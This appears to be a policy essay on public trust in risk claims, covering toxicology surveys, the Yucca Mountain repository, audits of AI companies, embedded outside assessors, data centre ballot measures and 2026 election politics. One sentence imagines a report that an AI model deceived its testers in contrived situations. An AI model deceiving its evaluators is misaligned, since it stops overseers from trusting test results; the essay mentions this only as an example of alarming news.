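Surveys about chemicals suggest that many people believe a test more readily when it finds harm. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic gave the same questionnaire to 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Both groups were divided on whether animal studies can predict effects on humans. The residents became much more confident in such studies when the question said that one had found evidence of cancer.

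In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues reported a similar comparison from Canada. Interviewers telephoned 1,506 members of the public in 1992, and 150 toxicologists answered a postal survey the following year. These are the shares who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Public | Toxicologists |
|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 60.3% | 66.0% |
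| If a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, it will cause cancer in humans | 82.3% | 51.3% |

At least 22 percent of the public must have accepted the second statement but not the first. Caution could explain this apparent inconsistency, since ignoring a real warning about cancer is worse than heeding a false one. A misunderstanding about dose could also explain it. Neil and Slovic's team found that fewer than a quarter of Americans in a national sample knew that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Someone who thinks a chemical is either safe or dangerous regardless of dose will find any positive test alarming. People might react the same way to a report that an AI model deceived its testers in a few contrived situations.

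The surveys included no statement about a study that found *no* cancer, so they show that people believe alarming tests, but it is only an inference that people doubt reassuring ones. Neither of the two statements specified who had run the study, so the results also don't distinguish distrust of companies from a general readiness to believe bad news.

The experts were biased too. Neil and colleagues found that toxicologists who worked for industry had somewhat more confidence in animal tests than other toxicologists did, but tended to have less when a test pointed to cancer. Safety staff at an AI company might likewise interpret their own tests in the company's favor without lying. A listener who suspects this has a reason to set *q* high even if the company's employees are honest.

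### Acting against expectations

Peters, Covello and McCallum argued in 1997 that an organisation gains credibility by defying people's negative stereotype of it. This might work because people who think a company puts profit first would expect it to issue a reassuring press release whether or not its product is safe. A careless company would rarely cancel a profitable product release, so people can learn more from a cancellation.

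López-Navarro, Llorens-Monzonís and Tortosa-Edo (2013) report in *The Effect of Social Trust on Citizens' Health Risk Perception* that Peters and colleagues traced trust to perceptions of openness and honesty, knowledge and expertise, and concern and care. The relative importance of these perceptions differed between industry and government. Hiring better engineers may therefore raise trust in a regulator and in an AI company by quite different amounts.

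López-Navarro and colleagues studied people living near a petrochemical complex in the Spanish port of Castellón, where nine companies operate. Residents who trusted the companies saw less risk to their health. Trust in the public institutions that inspect the companies had no significant direct link to perceived risk, but it had an indirect one, because residents who trusted the institutions also tended to trust the companies. The researchers attribute this indirect link to residents relying on the authorities to make companies obey the law, since residents cannot observe how a company manages pollution.

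One would expect this pattern if outside enforcement made a company's claims more believable. It conflicts with the studies of COVID-19, meat and climate change in which trust in industry did not predict perceived risk, perhaps because people living beside a refinery depend so directly on its operators. However, the researchers assumed the direction of causation when they built their model. Trust in the companies might instead have led residents to conclude that the inspectors were doing a good job.

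Companies also have to compete with their critics for public trust. López-Navarro and colleagues cite a review of 102 articles on the consequences of trust, 58 of which dealt with perceived risk. Trust in those responsible for a hazard was associated with lower perceived risk, and trust in their critics with higher perceived risk. An AI company may therefore fail to reassure people who do not distrust it but have more confidence in a scientist who contradicts it.

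### What outside audits add

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, which gave some participants extra information and included a conjoint experiment. Participants favoured companies that had audits, and valued external audits more than internal ones. The calculation predicts this if people think an outsider is less likely to pass an unsafe model.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives two other reasons why internal audits fail to convince outsiders. Companies conduct them differently, which makes the results hard to compare, and rarely share the results externally. Even a rigorous internal audit could do nothing for public trust because the public never hears the results.

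*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that research in several industries has consistently found that audits make an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting does. The paper argues for audits, but it also mentions that a favourable one could help a company defend itself in court. That gives a company a reason to look for an undemanding auditor, which a sceptic might hold against audits. Polls find very high public support for independent review of AI, but support for review in principle does not show whether people would believe a report by an auditor whom the company had picked.

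Elections offer a parallel, because voters cannot count the ballots themselves either. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues used experiments with 2,000 Americans to test which features of an audit give voters confidence in a legitimate result. How officials conducted the audit mattered much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If AI audits work the same way, the choice of auditor and the rules for publishing the report will affect trust more than a slightly better or worse test score.

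Companies may be able to benefit from transparent messages without an auditor. Xu and Dong (2026), in *The responsibility to inform*, assigned 270 people in the United States and 275 in China to read messages from AI companies that were either high or low in transparency. People who read the more transparent messages were more willing to engage with the company's product, because they felt that the company had given them substantial information and was prepared to answer for its actions. Feeling that the public could participate did not explain the effect in either country.

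The last finding seems to conflict with the study by Prissé and colleagues, in which attention to public feedback was among the things that increased trust the most. But readiness is a different outcome from trust. Xu and Dong define readiness as people's preparedness to understand, evaluate and use AI products, including their confidence in using them and intention to adopt them.

Among the American participants, transparent messages made a stronger first impression on those who did not hold businesses especially responsible for ethical AI. Those who did may have seen openness as the least a company could do. But feeling well informed did more to make them ready to use the product than it did for the others. Xu and Dong found neither difference in China.

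There is much less evidence on ethics statements. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, of which it classifies 17 under ethics and governance. Those 17 analyse ethical principles in theory or examine ways of governing AI. The review concludes from the wider literature that trust depends on technical features, an institution's history, and whether people think the institution shares the public's values. A list of principles does little to show that a company has a good record or shares those values. Any company can easily publish one without intending to follow it, so a distrustful reader has good reason to ignore it.

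### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside assessors work inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

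In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

Outside assessors of AI companies have less power than bank examiners. Examiners work for a public authority, and banks have to let them in, whereas the AI assessors have access because the companies agreed to it. Outside assessment is still a large improvement on a company assessing itself, because the assessors can see evidence the company would otherwise keep private and can publish conclusions it dislikes.

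The power to redact limits this improvement only if people think the company would abuse it. Suppose an assessor working freely would pass an unsafe model with probability 0.2. A favourable report would then raise a listener's belief that the model is safe from 70 to 92 percent, as a trusted company's own claim did. If the listener suspects that redactions would make half of the unfavourable reports on unsafe models look favourable, the probability of a favourable report on an unsafe model rises to 0.6, and the same report raises belief only to 80 percent. Neither company has said it wants such a power, and narrow redactions should not have this effect. But readers cannot see what was redacted, so an assessor could reassure them by stating in each report whether the missing material would change its conclusions.

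*Can AI be Auditable?* warns that when an audit takes place after release, fixes may come late and harm may spread in the meantime. Similarly, if an assessor finishes a report before release but publishes it months afterwards, the public will have been using the model without that information. Under the terms OpenAI described, it can request a delay in publication but not require one, so how often this happens depends largely on how often assessors agree.

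All of this assumes that people have heard of the assessors. Most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, and an evaluator such as METR is surely less familiar. Most people will probably know only that a news report called the assessment "independent", at least until a dispute over a redaction makes the terms of the arrangement widely known.

### Whether companies have kept earlier promises

A listener could also estimate *q* by checking whether a company's past claims were true. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) attempted something close to this. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for evidence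 that each of the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024.

The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. They averaged 17 percent in this category, or about 8 of 48 possible points, and 11 companies scored zero.

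These scores do not mean that the companies broke half their promises, because Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had made public, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security might keep its measures secret to avoid helping attackers. Some commitments also suited some signatories badly. For example, companies that largely do not build models had promised to protect model weights.

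The scores could be too generous in another way, because the researchers set aside press reports and leaks. A company could earn a point by publishing a convincing policy that its staff ignored. The scores measure how much of what the companies promised an outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents, which was about half. That is too little to justify either trusting the companies or concluding that they are dishonest. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilling them, and suggest that each company report on its progress after six months.

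### When testing produces bad news

A test that can only reassure people is not much of a test, so a company that publishes honest results will sometimes frighten them. How much depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose an outside auditor passes 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones (both figures are invented):

| Belief that the model is safe, before the audit | After a pass | After a fail |
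|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 13% |
| 30% | 67% | 3% |

For the more confident listener, a failed test lowers confidence by 57 points, while a pass raises it by only 22. For the sceptic, a fail lowers it by 27 points and a pass raises it by 37. Companies with a distrustful public therefore have less to lose from honest testing than those with a trusting one, provided that the public believes the auditor.

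The gains and losses cancel out exactly when weighted by how likely each result is. The confident listener expects a pass 72.5 percent of the time, and their average belief after the audit is still 70 percent. Someone who reasons this way cannot expect an audit to make them more confident on average. The audit's purpose is to make them more confident in models that pass and less confident in models that fail. A company gains on average only if its models are safer than people think.

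People don't reason exactly like this, and the animal-test surveys suggest that some would give a fail even more weight. But people can see more risk without losing trust in the company. In Eiser and White's study, openness slightly raised trust in the nuclear managers, and the warnings in *Safety Nudges* left overall trust in chatbots unchanged. In the experiments by Jaffe and colleagues, audits that found errors did little harm to voters' confidence unless the errors were huge.

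The exception for huge errors matters for AI because an auditor might find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even a fair procedure is unlikely to make people feel calm about such a finding, nor should it. But a good procedure might persuade them that the company will not release the model until it has dealt with the problem. Many people say they would accept the delay. The Quinnipiac University Poll's question on independent safety standards drew wide support even though it mentioned that the standards might slow development.

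### Executives' warnings

AI executives sometimes warn the public about their own industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). People expect executives to promote their products, so a warning from one should be credible. But people could also take it as a boast about how powerful the product is.

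Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes communications specialists who explain the CEOs' warnings differently. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed them partly to fundraising and perhaps a little to ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives argue that the warnings reflect genuine concern. Both motives could be present in the same person. According to the article, describing AI as immensely powerful supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. That message may appeal to investors even as it frightens consumers.

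The public seems inclined to take AI leaders' warnings seriously. Landymore reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults, conducted that September, in which only 26 percent thought the leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were almost certain that it could. Landymore concludes that the public largely believes the leaders, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. Some of the other 74 percent may have had no view of the leaders' motives, and people can fear AI because of films or what independent scientists have told them.

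In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 74 percent of respondents said they distrusted these leaders. If the two polls describe roughly the same population, at least 48 percent of Americans distrust the leaders but do not dismiss their warnings as a stunt. Many people responded similarly to animal tests, doubting them in general but believing them when they found cancer.

A warning can then affect how people hear the next safety claim, in ways that depend on how they took it. Consider again a listener who thinks a model is 70 percent likely to be safe and sets *q* at 0.9. Suppose that taking a warning seriously would lower the 70 percent to 40, and that seeing it as candid would lower *q* to 0.2. After the company later says that the model is safe, the listener's belief would be:

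| How the listener took the earlier warning | Belief after the company says "safe" |
|---|---|
| As promotion, and ignored it | 72% |
| As a real danger, from a candid company | 77% |
| As a real danger, from a company that is no more honest than before | 43% |

With these invented numbers, a candid warning makes the technology seem more dangerous, but it raises the listener's trust in the company so much that the listener ends up slightly more reassured than with no warning. The worst outcome for the company is in the last row, where people believe the danger but still don't believe the company. Together, the Politico and Quinnipiac results suggest that this group is large.

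It is easier to judge whether a warning is candid when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. An executive risks little by predicting mass unemployment. Calling for a slowdown could cost the company much more in lost sales, although a company that is already ahead might benefit if its rivals had to slow down too. Delaying its own model while competitors carried on would be more convincing than either statement. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent of Americans hold that view and describe industry leaders as wanting a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Most of the public and these executives now agree about the pace, but the poll does not show whether the executives persuaded anyone, or whether people who had heard their call for a slowdown thought better of them for it.

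### Being trusted and deserving trust

Most of this research asks what makes people believe a company, and treats more belief as a success. Whether it *is* one depends on the company. Suppose that 70 percent of models really are safe, and compare the *q* that the listener assumes with the company's real one:

| Company's real *q* | *q* the listener assumes | Listener's belief after "safe" | Share of such claims that are true |
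|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 72% | 72% |

In the second row, the listener trusts the company too little and may pass up a safe and useful product. In the third, the listener trusts the company too much, and 28 percent of the models it calls safe are dangerous. The listener in the last row is right, even though the result looks like a failure of public relations. Persuading that listener to assume a *q* of 0.2 would raise trust but leave the listener worse informed.

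Friendly communication can raise trust in a company whether or not its product is safe. The transparent messages that Xu and Dong tested made people more willing to use AI products, and they could presumably do the same for a product with serious hidden faults. An outside audit is more useful because its effect depends on whether the model is safe. If the auditor described above examines a safe model, a listener who starts out 70 percent sure that it is safe will end up 88 percent sure on average, compared with 72 percent if the company only makes a claim that people distrust. If the model is unsafe, the average after an audit is 29 percent, so the company would do much better to refuse the audit and make the claim.

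Once audits are common, a company's refusal to be audited is itself evidence against its safety claims. The company might have an innocent reason for refusing, such as the risk that an auditor would leak its trade secrets, but that reason becomes less convincing as more of its rivals admit auditors.

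## How public distrust reaches law and policy

Distrust of an industry can affect law and policy when voters elect candidates who oppose the industry, towns refuse to allow its buildings, states sue it, or legislators act on their own initiative. AI companies faced all four in 2026. Showing that distrust was responsible is harder, because voters and officials may have had other reasons, such as electricity bills or party loyalty. The best-documented precedent is a dispute over nuclear waste.

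### The repository in Nevada

In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site the Department of Energy would study for burying the country's most radioactive waste. Some experts thought the danger was tiny. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) quotes one who found the technical problems "embarrassingly easy" to solve and the political ones impossible. In June 1989 Nevada's legislature made it illegal for any person or government body to store such waste in the state.

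Flynn, Burns and colleagues (1992) surveyed Nevada residents for *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository*. They tested whether a proposed set of causes fit the correlations between people's answers. In their model, people who trusted the repository's managers less saw more risk, and people who saw more risk opposed the repository more. Some of the effect of perceived risk came from fear that the repository would stigmatise the area. Belief that it would bring economic benefits played no significant part.

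An earlier survey, from 1988, also found a strong link between political trust and perceived risk, according to *Public opposition to the siting of the high-level nuclear waste repository*. But in both surveys, people answered questions about a site that Congress had already imposed on them. Resentment of that decision could have caused both the distrust and the opposition.

The project continued for two decades despite public opposition. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator, was Senate majority leader, and Barack Obama, who had campaigned against the site, was about to become president. His administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and funding ended the following year. The government had spent about $15 billion by then, and the waste stayed at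 reactor sites around the country.

Officials treated distrust as part of the problem. The federal commission that Obama set up to find a new approach obtained a technical report on distrust, Tuler and Kasperson's *Social Distrust* (2010). In 2012 the commission recommended that future sites have the consent of the communities involved. Distrust is a documented cause of opposition in Nevada, subject to the usual doubts about survey evidence. The project ended because that opposition lasted long enough for politicians who shared it to gain power in Washington.

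Opponents of AI have no target comparable to the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository. Nevada could hold up the national plan for nuclear waste because Congress had chosen only one site, whereas an AI company can usually build a data center elsewhere if a town refuses it. The repository also never opened, so cancelling it took away nothing the public was using. About half of American adults already use AI chatbots, and many of them would notice if a law restricted what the chatbots could do.

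### Local votes on data centres

Data centres, the large computing facilities that train and run AI models, are the part of the AI industry most like a waste repository. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area, including 31 percent who strongly opposed them, and 21 percent favoured them. Opposition had grown by the summer.

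On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, by pollster Alex Lundry's count. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Other counts put the total at 41 measures, also with only one exception. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four decisions that had opened farmland to data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

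Lundry found that restrictions won an average of 76 percent of the vote where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent where it did not. The 64 percent figure covers only nine measures, including the one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, where restrictions got about 25 percent. The other eight averaged about 69 percent. The label may have added some votes for restrictions, but most voters wanted them either way.

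Voters gave mostly local reasons. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists water, electricity and land use, noise, and pressure on local grids. People can object to all of these without distrusting AI companies. Levy (2026) reports in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* that President Trump has defended data centres by pointing to the jobs and taxes they bring. If people respond as they did in Nevada, that argument will have little effect on those who distrust the builders.

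Some evidence suggests that distrust contributed to opposition to data centres. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes focus groups in which some people wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance or let technology companies collect more personal information. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily connected the opposition to a longstanding distrust of large technology companies, though he also warned against dismissing concerns about bills and water as irrational. Focus groups cannot show how common a suspicion is, and Persily was giving an interpretation. A better test would be a survey of voters in these towns that measured both their trust in the companies and their worry about bills.

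### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in building data centres. Democrats took control of Georgia's utility regulator for the first time since 1996. These officials can change policy directly, but Ruddock cautions that victories in statewide races rarely depend on a single issue.

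Voters can count data centres as one of several major factors and still choose a candidate because of prices, so polls that seem to disagree about how much AI mattered can both be right. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at the event Mills covered that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

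Politicians risk little by ignoring a low-priority demand that rarely decides votes, but voters would not necessarily object if they acted on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Lundry thinks voters were mainly angry about the cost of living, and that data centres were a visible part of that problem. If so, cheaper electricity could reduce the pressure on AI companies without increasing trust in them.

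Voters worried about AI also had no clear party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, reported by Fortune, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

Annenberg's survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents said whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled various issues better. On AI regulation, 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans expected her to have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration. The lack of a party divide makes a bipartisan law easier to imagine, but gives voters less reason to switch parties over AI. Neither question measured trust in AI companies, so the results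 can't show that distrust changed votes.

Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns quoted by Mills. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance, but he had not seen either governor's private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, which shows how hard it is to draw lessons about one issue from individual results.

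### Industry money

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give money to candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

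Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on his own initiative. The act requires the companies that build the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The opposing money may have helped keep one critic out of Congress, but voters still chose a candidate who wanted safeguards. Other legislators may nevertheless have concluded that writing such laws is politically risky.

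After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for tighter limits on corporate power, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and AI. This is one of the few signs in 2026 that the industry's reputation changed anyone's political behaviour, but it rests on a critic's interpretation of spending records. Super PACs might also prefer safe seats because the winners stay in Congress for a long time.

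The election results are a poor test of whether voters punished candidates backed by AI money. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But that total includes races with cryptocurrency backing, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards. A bad year for Republicans explains these losses at least as well as distrust does.

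Even when the industry loses elections, it can lobby the winners. One of its main aims, a federal law to override state rules on AI, has little public support. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* cites a November 2025 YouGov poll in which 57 percent of Americans opposed adding such a provision to a defence bill and 19 percent supported it. But in Annenberg's survey, 52 percent preferred the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI. Many people seem to want national rules without stopping their own state from going further. A company could cite the Annenberg survey to support a law that most people in the YouGov poll opposed.

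### Competition with China

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. But in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

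Public Citizen also cites a 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The wording favored the careful option, since it mentioned keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. Opinion may have changed since, but AP-NORC's more neutral question gives a similar ranking.

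Competition with China is thus an obstacle mainly because officials believe in it. A president who thinks slower development would endanger national security has a reason to resist public opinion, and most voters expect presidents to do that sometimes on defence. The argument from competition is also stronger against a long pause, which might let a Chinese company catch up, than against a requirement to report accidents, which would hardly slow anyone down.

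### Lawsuits and the White House accord

Lawsuits can go ahead without the support of a majority of voters or legislators. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

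Most state attorneys general are elected, so an unpopular company makes an attractive target, but no public evidence shows that polls influenced the decision to sue OpenAI. A court could rule either way regardless of public opinion, because the suits depend on what OpenAI told the public and what its product did. Distrust may be more a result of the suits than a cause of them, since litigation can force a company to hand over internal documents. If those documents showed that OpenAI knew of dangers it denied, they would be the kind of news that, in Slovic's study of nuclear managers, damaged trust the most.

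The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to explain. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

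The accord came five weeks before the midterms, when most Americans distrusted AI leaders, so an administration worried about votes had a motive to act. But it also came weeks after heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and after a summer of warnings about rogue agents. Any of these could have led to the accord, and no published evidence shows that officials were responding to public distrust.

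The accord's terms match only part of what the public says it wants. Outside auditors are somewhat independent, but less so than inspectors the company does not hire. Large majorities support a public authority that can stop a release, but the accord does not create one, and its commitments are voluntary. When researchers checked the voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023, they could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. The accord could therefore satisfy the demand for action without providing much oversight, at least until the minimum standards specify what auditors will check.

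### Whether policy should follow public perception

Risk researchers have disputed for decades whether public distrust ought to influence policy. Slovic argues that experts and the public often mean different things by risk. An expert may count expected deaths per year, while other people also ask who chose the risk, who benefits and whether it threatens future generations. These are questions of value, and toxicologists and engineers have no special authority to settle them. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic concluded that restoring trust might require going well beyond clearer explanations of experts' decisions and sharing power with the public.

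The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that such values should count, but thinks that many public fears result from mistakes about facts. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that people overestimate dangers they can easily picture and neglect how unlikely those dangers are. Governments that follow those fears may spend heavily on small risks and do too little about larger ones. They may also create new dangers, for instance by replacing nuclear power with coal. Sunstein would give more weight to expert agencies that compare the costs and benefits of each rule.

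Sunstein often uses an experiment from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) to show that fear can make people neglect probability. Participants were asked how much they would pay to avoid an imagined electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of a shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. To avoid losing $20, the typical answer was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance. People took probability into account when money was at stake but almost ignored it for the shock.

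*Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein by Dan Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil, objects that people's views of risk express their ideas of a good society, and that treating those views as errors removes these ideas from politics. Sunstein answered that values cannot settle a factual question such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Both points seem right, but it is hard to tell whether a particular dispute is about values or facts.

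The data centre votes contain both kinds. A campaigner in Texas told Ruddock that rural people saw money going to data centres while their schools closed, a complaint about fairness that better data on water use would not answer. But CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people said they knew a lot about the facilities. Sunstein's warning applies most clearly to voters who are afraid of losing control of AI. They can block a data centre in their town, but the company can train the same model elsewhere with no more testing than before.

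Sunstein's remedy works best when experts roughly agree on the size of a danger, as many did on nuclear waste, but AI experts disagree about the danger from AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. The median answer was 5 percent on some versions of the question, so many others put the chance far lower.

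Differences of that size can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that an AI accident would do $10 trillion of harm, and that a rule costing $100 billion would reduce the chance of it by a fifth (all these figures are invented):

| Expert's estimate of the chance of an accident | Expected benefit of the rule | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 billion | No |
| 5% | $100 billion | Breaks even |
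| 10% | $200 billion | Yes |

If an agency hired mostly experts who shared one opinion, its calculation would reflect that opinion but look like a neutral finding. Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can estimate. He and Slovic therefore disagree less about the worst AI risks than about nuclear waste.

Most AI experts share the public's distrust of AI companies. Public Citizen cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center report in which 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similar majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much. This agreement makes it harder for officials to dismiss public distrust as uninformed.

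Slovic's remedy is hard to apply to AI because a new model can affect people in every country on the day of its release, whereas the Department of Energy knew which state's residents to consult about Yucca Mountain. The local votes gave power to people living near data centres, many of whom used it to object to noise, water use and bills. A citizens' panel with a say over releases would be closer to what Slovic proposed, but someone would first have to decide which countries' citizens sit on it.
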